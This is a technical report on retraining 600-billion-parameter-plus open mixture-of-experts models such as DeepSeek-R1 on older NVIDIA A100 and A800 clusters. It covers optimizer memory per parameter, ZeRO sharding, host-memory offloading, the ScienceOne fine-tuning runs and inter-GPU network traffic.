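# Full-parameter and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of 600-billion-parameter open models on A100 and A800 clusters

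## The models, the training methods and the older hardware

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its parameters (or weights), the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model and train it further. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and by late 2026 several open models had more than a trillion. Retraining such a model takes more than the few servers needed to run it, because the training algorithm keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight it may change.

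Many companies, universities and public computing centres own clusters of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, or of the A800, NVIDIA's version of the A100 for the Chinese market. GPUs are the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI. InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, links the servers in these clusters. Both chips date from before 2023. It matters whether a cluster of that age can retrain a frontier-scale open model in full, or can only run the model and train small additions to it, because export controls and chip tracking concentrate on newer GPUs and constrain retraining much less if the older ones are enough.

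### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, the list has 7,168 entries, a length known as the hidden size. The list passes through 61 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The first three layers have one ordinary feed-forward network each. The other 58 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. Each of these has 256 small networks called routed experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses. These figures come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). According to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 is the same size as V3, with 671 billion parameters, of which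 37 billion are active, meaning that they take part in processing a given token.

The choice of experts is a short calculation. Each routed expert in a layer has its own vector e. For a token with representation u, the layer multiplies u by each of the 256 vectors and squeezes every result into a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum, which gives eight weights g that add up to 1. The output of the feed-forward part is then

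h = u + E_shared(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

where E₁ to E₈ are the eight chosen experts.

If most tokens went to a handful of experts, the GPUs that hold the others would sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a small bias to each expert's score, used only to choose the eight experts for each token. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. It also limits each token to experts on at most four nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) to reduce traffic between them. DeepSeek stopped adjusting the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of pre-training. Anyone who retrains the model on a different mix of text starts with those fixed biases and has to monitor whether the load stays balanced.

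The routed experts hold about 654 billion parameters, 97% of the model. There are 256 of them in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in total. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. A token passes through nine experts in each of the 58 layers, and so uses 23 billion expert parameters. Most of the other 14 billion parameters active for each token are in attention, the three ordinary layers and the vocabulary tables (author's calculation from the published dimensions).

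DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic per token depends on its 37 billion active parameters, while its memory use depends on all 671 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model without experts, uses all its parameters for every token, so it has 11 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but takes up less memory. The owner of a small cluster cannot save memory by leaving out unused experts, because training uses all of them. In a batch of one million tokens, the average expert in each MoE layer receives 31,250 tokens (author's calculation).

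### What retraining means

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for DeepSeek-V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens long. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, reason at length or use tools. An outsider who downloads the weights can add more post-training, but has to decide which weights may change and what the model learns from.

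Full-parameter fine-tuning continues training a finished model and lets every weight change. The alternative is to freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which supplies two thin matrices, B and A, for a frozen matrix W, and the model computes with W + BA. For example, an expert matrix of 7,168 by 2,048 holds 14.7 million weights. A rank-16 adapter, whose thin matrices each have a short side of 16, adds 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456 weights, about 1% as many (author's calculation). The frozen weights must still be in memory because the model computes with them, but the training algorithm stores its extra numbers only for the added weights.

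Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For each token of an example, training raises the probability the model assigns to that token, given everything before it. The procedure is the same as in pre-training, but it uses far less text, which is chosen more carefully.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers it writes itself rather than on example answers. It writes them in a stage called the rollout, a program or another model scores them, and the training step adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cluster must therefore generate text as well as train the model. GRPO, DeepSeek's variant of RL, compares several answers to the same question. Both SFT and RL can change every weight or only an adapter, and full-parameter RL is the most demanding on hardware.

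Post-training used to account for a very small share of training compute. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pre-train V3, 119,000 to extend the length of text it can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, all on NVIDIA's H800. Those 5,000 hours are 0.2% of the total, and DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs could have completed them in about two and a half hours (author's calculation). The figure somewhat understates the compute behind post-training, because it excludes earlier experiments and the training of the R1-series model from which V3 acquired part of its reasoning. Even with a generous allowance for both, a lack of GPU-hours is unlikely to stop the owner of an older cluster from doing a modest SFT run. However short the run, though, the cluster has to hold the whole model and its training data structures in memory at once.

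Developers have since put more computing into this stage and gained more from it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as its predecessor, K3, and had no new pre-training. Moonshot put much more computing into post-training, above all RL across hundreds of fields at once. The model's score on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to about 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). RL may not account for the whole gain, because Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computing, as 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Still, a gain of that size without new pre-training makes it important who can post-train the largest open models.

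### Open models in late 2026

R1, with 671 billion parameters, is a convenient standard case because DeepSeek documented V3 so thoroughly, but larger models have since been released. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 744 billion parameters, according to the technology site Brain Drip. Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed a trillion in mid-2025, and AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2* describes K2.5, from January 2026, as an upgraded version of it. DeepSeek gives 1.6 trillion for the preview of its V4-Pro, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, notes that the final release's model card lists 1.7 trillion. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion for that model.

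| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | *LLMs4All* |
| Kimi K2 (upgraded as K2.5) | mid-2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | AgentWiki |
| GLM-5 | early 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | Brain Drip |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | DeepSeek |
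| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 问舟 |

From R1 to K3, the total number of parameters grew 4.2 times and the number of active parameters grew 2.8 times, so memory needs rose faster than compute needs. By 问舟's figure, the weights of K3.1 Pro alone take up about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit format, nearly all the GPU memory of nine servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each. A cluster with barely enough capacity to retrain R1 cannot retrain K3. Its owner could instead choose a smaller model such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

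Moonshot lets users modify and fine-tune K3, and it published some of its training software with the weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The only NVIDIA chip Yicai names in the test environment is the H200, a generation newer than the A100, so owners of older clusters may have to adapt the software themselves.

### The GPUs

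The most quoted figure for a GPU is its arithmetic speed, measured in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), which depends on the number format. Training usually uses BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses 8 bits, which halves the memory per number and doubles the speed on chips that can compute in it, but the A100 and A800 cannot. For large models, the amount of GPU memory, the speed at which the chip reads it, and the connections between GPUs matter just as much. NVLink connects the GPUs inside a node, and InfiniBand connects the nodes.

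The A100 figures below come from NVIDIA's datasheet, and the A800 figures come from Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*. For the H100, the A100's successor, NVIDIA lists speeds "with sparsity", which the chip reaches only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the table gives half the listed speed. The H800 is the version of the H100 for China. Its NVLink speed comes from Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, and the table uses the H100's figures for its memory and arithmetic speed. The figures for the H20, a later chip for China, come from a press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

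| GPU | Memory | Memory bandwidth | BF16 speed | FP8 speed | NVLink | Usual InfiniBand card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | 40 GB | 1.56 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | none | 600 GB/s | HDR, 200 Gbit/s |
| A100 80 GB | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | none | 600 GB/s | HDR, 200 Gbit/s |
| A800 80 GB | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | none | 400 GB/s | HDR, 200 Gbit/s |
| H800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 400 GB/s | NDR, 400 Gbit/s |
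| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s | NDR, 400 Gbit/s |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s | NDR, 400 Gbit/s |

All rows describe the module version of each chip (SXM), which fits on a board with fast links among all its GPUs. The last column follows a convention. NVIDIA pairs A100 clusters with HDR and H100 clusters with NDR in its own comparisons, and the table extends that to the other chips of each generation, but buyers can and do choose other networks. The A100 and A800 also come as plug-in cards, which an NVLink bridge can join only in pairs. A cluster of several hundred A800s may therefore be much worse for training than the table suggests if its owner bought cards.

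According to Lenovo, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed, which is 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) instead of 600. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 also have 400 GB/s. (The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 160 GB/s. The 400 figure counts both directions together, so each direction has 200, of which a program gets roughly 160 in practice.) An A800 cluster therefore matches DeepSeek's in NVLink speed, but it has less than a third of the BF16 throughput per GPU, half the InfiniBand speed with the usual cards, and no FP8 support.

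The lack of FP8 support on A100s and A800s affects speed and memory more than quality. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, and tested this choice by training two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. The error of the FP8 versions stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 versions. Since BF16 was the baseline, there is no obvious reason to expect a worse result from retraining the model in BF16 on A100s, although the run would be slower.

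The H20 is newer than the A100 but slower at arithmetic. Its BF16 speed is less than half the A100's, and even its FP8 speed, 296 TFLOPS, is slightly below the A100's 312 in BF16. But it has 20% more memory than the larger-memory version of the A100 and reads it about twice as fast. An RL run includes both training and generation. Training steps process many tokens together and depend heavily on arithmetic speed, which favours the A100. Generation produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU reads many weights but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed matters more and the H20 is faster.

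## Memory for weights, gradients, optimizer states and activations

In 16-bit format, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up 1.34 TB, which fits into 17 A100s with 80 GB each. Full-parameter fine-tuning needs six to nine times as much memory for just the weights and the numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. It also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the GPUs hold until they have computed the changes to the weights. The size of the smallest usable cluster depends on both amounts and on how much data the owner can move from GPU memory to the servers' main memory.

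### Bytes per parameter

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and the software measures the error, called the loss. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Finally the optimizer changes the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight w, called moments:

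m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α × m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the gradient, α is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are numbers slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero. The average m smooths out noise between batches. Dividing by √v gives all weights steps of similar size, close to α, regardless of gradient size.

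The optimizer also keeps a master copy of each weight in FP32, a 32-bit format, because BF16 has only two or three significant digits and would lose small updates. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam changes a weight by about 0.00001 per step. That is less than half the gap, so rounding would return the weight to its old value every time (author's calculation). The optimizer therefore adds the changes to the FP32 copy and makes a fresh BF16 copy for the next step.

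*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2019) gives a total of 16 bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training with Adam: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, and 4 each for the master copy of the weight and Adam's two moments. Other number formats give totals between 12 and 18 bytes.

| Bytes per parameter | BF16 weights | Gradients | FP32 master weights | Two moments | Total for 671 billion parameters | A100s of 80 GB, at least |
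|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8.1 TB | 101 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9.4 TB | 118 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12.1 TB | 151 |

The totals and GPU counts are the author's calculations. They leave no room for activations, and a cluster of 40 GB A100s would need twice as many GPUs.

Some training programs keep gradients in FP32 because a step often sums the gradients of many small batches, and BF16 would lose part of each addition. Moments need less precision. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a report on NVIDIA's training library, finds that storing them in BF16 and converting them to FP32 only to compute the update has a negligible effect on training. In its accounting, DeepSeek-V3 takes 18 bytes per parameter with FP32 moments and 14 with BF16 moments. The 12-byte row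 matches the model's pre-training settings in *DeepSeek V3*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge software.

Omitting the master copy saves memory too. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) uses BF16 weights and gradients with FP32 moments, which also takes 12 bytes per parameter. Its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models matched the accuracy of models trained with standard software. The rounding example suggests that omitting the master copy is riskier at the very low learning rates common in fine-tuning.

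The Muon optimizer can reduce the total further. It keeps one moment, a running average of the gradients, where Adam keeps two. This cuts the 16-byte row to 12 bytes and the 18-byte row to 14 (author's calculation). Muon applies only to matrices, but those make up nearly all of DeepSeek-V3. Yan and colleagues say that it also takes significantly fewer training steps than AdamW, the common variant of Adam. However, Muon is harder to divide among GPUs because it needs the complete matrix for orthogonalization, the step that makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

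8-bit optimizers store each moment in a single byte. With BF16 gradients, the total is 10 bytes per parameter, or 6.7 TB, which needs at least 84 A100s (author's calculation). The A100 lacks FP8 arithmetic but can in principle still use these optimizers, because they only store the moments in 8 bits and calculate in FP32. The software has to do the conversion. Even with an 8-bit optimizer, an R1-sized model therefore needs ten or more servers, unless some of the data is kept outside GPU memory.

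### Dividing the data among GPUs

The oldest way to train on many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch, and averages its gradients with the others. That cannot work when one copy takes up more than 10 TB. The ZeRO method keeps the same division of text but splits, or shards, the stored numbers among the GPUs in up to three stages. For P parameters at 16 bytes each and N GPUs, Rajbhandari and colleagues' accounting gives these amounts:

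| ZeRO stage | What the GPUs share out | Memory per GPU | DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 16P | 10,736 GB |
| 1 | optimizer state | 4P + 12P/N | 2,715 GB |
| 2 | optimizer state and gradients | 2P + 14P/N | 1,379 GB |
| 3 | optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16P/N | 42 GB |

The last column is the author's calculation. With ZeRO alone, only stage 3 reduces memory use to anywhere near the capacity of a real GPU. PyTorch's fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) does the same as stage 3. The distributed optimizer in NVIDIA's software resembles stage 1 and relies on other methods to divide the weights.

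Under stage 3, no GPU stores a complete layer. Right before computing a layer, the GPUs collect its weights from one another, and afterward they discard the parts they collected. *ZeRO++* (2023) explains that they collect all weights twice in each step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then sum the gradients and send each GPU the portion for the weights it stores. Rajbhandari and colleagues report 50% more traffic than with ordinary data parallelism.

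One mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 11.3 billion parameters, which take up 22.6 GB in BF16 (author's calculation). If the software gathers a whole layer's weights from other GPUs at once, every GPU needs that much free memory to hold them, even though each token uses only nine of the layer's experts.

Expert parallelism avoids the problem by keeping a few experts permanently on each GPU and sending the tokens to them. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers, and each group passes its output to the next. NVIDIA combines both methods with sharding. Its version of FSDP shards each expert only among the GPUs that hold a copy of it, and shards the attention layers among all the data-parallel GPUs.

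### Activations

The backward pass needs many results of the forward pass. To compute the gradients of a weight matrix, for example, the GPU needs the matrix's inputs, so it must store them for every token until the backward pass reaches that layer. The amount of memory this takes depends on text length, batch size and the software, and it can exceed everything else. Yan and colleagues give a breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs, before any memory-saving measures. The layers are split into four pipeline stages, and each layer's experts are spread over 64 GPUs, four per GPU.

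| Data | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| Master weights and moments | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |
| Total | 199.5 GB |

The first two rows match the bytes-per-parameter accounting. A GPU in this layout handles about 15 layers. It stores about 2.6 billion expert parameters that no other GPU holds, and 3.5 billion attention and shared-expert parameters that are duplicated across 64 GPUs. At 6 bytes per parameter for BF16 weights and FP32 gradients, these take 37 GB. The optimizer state adds 12 bytes per expert parameter and one sixty-fourth of that for each of the others, for a total of 32 GB (author's calculation). Because of the duplication, the 256 GPUs hold 17.5 TB of weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a single copy would take only about 12 TB.

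An 80 GB GPU would have 11.5 GB left for 131 GB of activations. NVIDIA's engineers reduce the total in several ways.

One measure, which they call memory-efficient permutation, costs nothing. Each of the eight chosen experts multiplies a token x by a first matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function φ and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. The layer then weights the result by the expert's score p. Because p is a single number, it can go in earlier:

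p × W₂φ(W₁x) = W₂(p × φ(W₁x))

Both sides give the same output as long as the experts have no bias terms. To compute the gradient of p, the backward pass needs every expert's finished output in the left-hand version, but only φ(W₁x) in the right-hand version. The GPU can quickly recompute φ(W₁x) from W₁x, which it has to store anyway. The change saves 26.3 GB per GPU.

Recomputation saves more memory but adds some computation, because the GPU discards certain results after the forward pass and computes them again for the backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the inputs to its attention calculation and then expands them, and recomputing only the expanded version saves 30.4 GB. Recomputing the layers' normalization steps saves another 8.2 GB, and recomputing the nonlinear function in the experts saves 3.8 GB. Together, the three save 42.4 GB and add less than 5% to the computation.

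Storing the moments in BF16 saves another 10 to 12 GB. FP8 training would save about 16 GB of activations, but not on an A100. If the BF16-compatible savings add up in full, about 120 GB remains (author's calculation), which is 1.5 times the capacity of an 80 GB GPU. Yan and colleagues get below 80 GB, but the H100 set-up they tuned for the model uses 1,024 GPUs, eight pipeline stages and FP8.

A cruder option on A100s is full recomputation, in which the GPU keeps only the input of each layer and recomputes everything inside it. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the length in most of NVIDIA's benchmarks, a layer's input takes up 4,096 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 59 MB. Because the pipeline processes several texts at once, its first stage holds up to about 75 such inputs, or 4.4 GB. Together with weights, gradients and BF16 moments, that makes about 62 GB, plus working space for the layer that the GPU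 is recomputing (author's calculation). On paper, 256 A100s could therefore train DeepSeek-V3 on short texts without using host memory. Full recomputation adds about 33% to the computation, and in an MoE layer the GPUs also have to send the tokens to the experts a second time.

The working space can be large because the software makes eight copies of each token, one per expert, before sending them out, and holds several of these enlarged buffers at once. *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (Tarafder, Kestor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight H100s with a small four-layer model that also sends each token to eight experts. Memory use was around 14 GB between MoE blocks and rose to as much as 51 GB inside them, even with recomputation on. The paper's method avoids building the full buffer by passing expert weights or tokens around a ring of GPUs. It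 reduced the peak by 13.9 GiB without changing the results, though the tests used models of 30 to 57 billion parameters, which are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

Uneven routing increases peak memory use. If a batch sends many tokens to one expert, the GPU that holds it needs more memory than the others, and the run stops if any GPU runs out. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can cause this imbalance, so it requires more spare memory than an estimate based on average use would provide.

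Activation memory grows roughly in proportion to text length. Adding pipeline stages or spreading the experts across more GPUs does little to reduce this growth, so developers split each text among several GPUs, which is called sequence or context parallelism. If eight GPUs share a text of 32,000 tokens, each stores activations for 4,000 tokens.

### Moving data to host memory

A server's host memory is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper. Optimizer state is a good candidate for it, because training uses the state only once per step. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, looked for the best way to divide the work between GPU and CPU, the server's ordinary processor. The work in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it has to stay on the GPUs. Updating the weights takes the same work however many tokens the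 batch has, and a CPU can manage it. They also showed that moving a whole category of data to the host, such as the gradients or the moments, involves at least 4 bytes of traffic per parameter in each step. One arrangement achieves this minimum and frees the most GPU memory:

1. The GPUs run the forward pass with the BF16 weights in their own memory.
2. During the backward pass, they send each gradient to host memory as soon as it is ready, 2 bytes per parameter. Much of this happens while they compute the next gradients.
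3. The CPU updates the master weights and moments, which never leave host memory.
4. The CPU rounds the new weights to 16 bits and returns them to the GPUs, another 2 bytes per parameter.

On a cluster, each GPU exchanges only its own share of the model with the host, and the CPUs of all servers work in parallel. Some versions keep the weights in host memory too. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes a variant in which the GPUs receive a fresh copy of the weights at the start of every step.

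The GPUs can also do the optimizer update. The software loads the optimizer state from the host one chunk at a time, fetching the next chunk while it updates the current one and writes it back. This moves more data than updating on the CPUs, but GPUs compute the update much faster. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) used this method to train the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei accelerators with only 64 GB each.

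A rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3 on A100s needs measured speeds for the host link and the CPU update. The A100 connects to its host through PCIe 4, which reaches about 26 GB/s in practice, according to Yuan and colleagues. Ren and colleagues measured 2.57 seconds for a CPU update of 10 billion parameters on a server from around 2018.

| Per training step | 128 A100s (16 nodes) | 256 A100s (32 nodes) |
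|---|---|---|
| Gradients to the host | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Update on the CPUs | 11 s | 5 s |
| New weights to the GPUs | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Alternative: FP32 state to the GPUs in chunks | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Alternative: FP32 state back to the host | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |

These are the author's estimates and assume each GPU has its own PCIe link. Transfers take twice as long in servers where two GPUs share a link. Eight GPUs loading state at full speed also read over 200 GB/s from host memory, which may slow the alternative method further. Newer CPUs should shorten the update.

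Even the slowest case adds only seconds to a step. Larger batches make this a smaller fraction of the step time, because the GPUs do more work per update. Yan and colleagues measured a worst-case slowdown of about 2% for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 H100s with texts of at least 16,000 tokens. The slowdown is more noticeable with small batches. Ren and colleagues reduced it by letting the CPU update the weights while the GPUs worked on the next batch with slightly outdated ones. This raised throughput by 12 to 59%. When training began with a few dozen ordinary steps, it did not harm the accuracy of their two test models, which were much smaller.

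Better software can probably gain more, since DeepSpeed, Microsoft's implementation of ZeRO, is far from the fastest way to use host memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps everything in host memory and passes the model through a single GPU layer by layer. It trained models of 14 billion parameters 1.84 times as fast as DeepSpeed.

Host memory can also run out. With FP32 moments and 16-bit gradients, the host must hold 14 bytes per parameter, or 9.4 TB in total. Across 16 nodes, that is 0.59 TB each, or 0.67 TB if the weights are there as well (author's calculation). Eight-GPU A100 servers commonly have 1 or 2 TB. Sixteen nodes with 1 TB each therefore have enough, but not by a wide margin, and some software uses much more than this. In Yuan and colleagues' single-GPU tests for *Horizon-LM*, PyTorch's FSDP used 23 to 25 bytes of host memory per parameter.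 At 25 bytes, DeepSeek-V3 would need 1.05 TB on each of 16 nodes, which is too much for 1 TB servers but would leave almost half the memory free on 2 TB servers.

### The ScienceOne experiments

The estimates can be checked against real runs. In March 2025 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Wenge Technology published their code and results for full-parameter SFT of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025; "617B" is a slip for 671B). The cluster had 32 nodes, each with eight 80 GB H100s, 2 TB of host memory and 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand. The training set had about 100,000 examples, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

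The software was DeepSpeed with ZeRO stage 3, which the team combined with sequence parallelism. They tried eight configurations, each for one pass through the data:

| Nodes (GPUs) | GPUs sharing each text | Batch size per GPU | Offloading | Learning rate | Memory per GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (128) | 8 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 30 GB | trainable |
| 32 (256) | 8 | 1 | yes | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 32 GB | trainable |
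| 32 (256) | 4 | 1 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 25 GB | trainable |
| 32 (256) | 1 | 1 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 30 GB | trainable |
| 32 (256) | 4 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 74 GB | trainable, recommended |
| 32 (256) | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | out of memory |
| 32 (256) | 4 | 1 | no | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | out of memory |
| 32 (256) | 1 | 1 | no | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | out of memory |

The loss typically fell from about 3.5 to about 1.2 over one pass through reasoning examples the team had compiled. The runs therefore did train the model, although a lower loss on the training data is weak evidence of the model's quality.

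Training fit on 128 GPUs because the optimizer state and gradients were offloaded to the hosts. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 10.7 TB, but the GPUs have only 10.24 TB between them. With offloading, they have to hold just the 1.34 TB of BF16 weights, or 10.5 GB each. The remaining 20 GB or so of the measured 30 GB per GPU is about the size of one complete MoE layer, so it may have been a layer temporarily gathered from the other GPUs. The 16 hosts had 32 TB of memory, about three times what they needed (author's calculation).

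The failed runs on 256 GPUs came much closer to fitting in memory. At 16 to 18 bytes per parameter, each GPU has to hold 42 to 47 GB before it processes any text. The same configurations with offloading used 25 GB when four GPUs shared a text and 30 GB when each GPU took a whole one. The totals are 67 to 77 GB, just under the limit (author's calculation). But the measured figures are rough and probably miss short peaks. A GPU used about 30 GB on one whole text but about 74 GB on quarters of two texts, which have half as many tokens. That makes no sense if both figures are peaks. Free memory can also be unusable because it is scattered in pieces that are too small. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw large models run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

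So 256 GPUs with 80 GB each can be enough in principle, but not for this software with texts this long. By the estimate above, NVIDIA's layout should fit with full recomputation and texts of 4,096 tokens. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3*, a documentation page for its fine-tuning library NeMo AutoModel, describes an SFT recipe for the updated model DeepSeek-V3.2 that the company validated on 256 H100s. That recipe uses pipeline parallelism and trains on HellaSwag, a collection of short passages for the model to complete, so its activations should be much smaller than ScienceOne's.

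These results should carry over to 80 GB A100s and A800s, which have as much memory as the H100. An A100 server with 2 TB of host memory also matches the H100 servers' host memory. ScienceOne's guide does not call for FP8 training. The remaining differences, including a PCIe link about half as fast, affect speed rather than whether a run fits.

A100s with 40 GB are less certain to have enough memory. Four of the five successful configurations used 32 GB or less per GPU, which would leave at least 8 GB free, but unrecorded peaks in memory use could easily exceed that. Anyone using these cards would have to split texts among more GPUs or use more nodes.

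### Storage for checkpoints

The software regularly saves checkpoints so that training can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint has to contain the optimizer state as well as the weights. Each of ScienceOne's checkpoints took up about 7.4 TB, which is close to the size of an FP32 master copy and two FP32 moments. Those require 12 bytes for each of 671 billion parameters, or 8.05 trillion bytes, which is 7.3 TB in the binary units that many programs display (author's calculation). ScienceOne recommends at least 100 TB of solid-state storage, enough for 13 checkpoints.

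To run the finished model, the team had to convert the checkpoint to a common format. The conversion ran on a single server and needed far more than its 2 TB of host memory, so they extended the memory with an 8 TB file on disk. NVIDIA's library avoids much of this trouble by having each GPU save its own part of the model. A later run can then read the parts it needs, even if it divides the model among a different number of GPUs. After training, the owner can delete the optimizer state and keep only the 1.34 TB of BF16 weights, which ScienceOne suggests running on four nodes.

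## Network traffic inside and between nodes

A cluster with enough memory for DeepSeek-R1 can still be too slow to be useful if its GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. The wait depends on how the training software splits the model and which link the data takes. Inside a node, NVLink carries up to 300 GB/s in each direction for an A100 and 200 GB/s for an A800. Between nodes, a 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand card carries 25 GB/s. Some A100 nodes have eight of these cards, one per GPU. Others have four, or just one, which gives each GPU about 3 GB/s when all eight share it.

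Transfer times are hard to interpret without computing times for comparison. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the model's developers Zhao, Deng and colleagues, reports that training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token. An A100 running at its peak of 312 TFLOPS would need 0.8 milliseconds (ms) per token, but real programs run well below the peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, or 125 TFLOPS, an A100 takes 2.0 ms per token, and an H100 at 40% of its BF16 peak takes 0.63 ms (author's calculation).

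### What each way of splitting the model sends

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs, so several GPUs work on the same token at once. Each GPU produces a partial result, and the GPUs have to add up these results and share the sum before the next operation can start. This exchange is called an all-reduce. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) count two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Their tests on A100 servers showed that tensor parallelism works well inside a server, over NVLink, but that larger models need pipeline parallelism between servers. A poor combination of the two cut throughput by up to half, even on a fast network.

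In DeepSeek-V3, tensor parallelism is mainly useful for attention, because the experts are already small. Using it only there requires one all-reduce per layer in each pass. If eight GPUs share the work, each sends about 3.1 MB per token. At 80% of NVLink's nominal speed, this adds about 5% to the computing time on A100s and 8% on A800s. Over InfiniBand at 25 GB/s, it would add about 50%. H800s have the same NVLink speed as A800s but compute three times as fast, so the added time inside a node is 24% (author's calculation). DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it trained V3. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the H800's limited NVLink, which is a weaker reason to avoid it on an A800 cluster.

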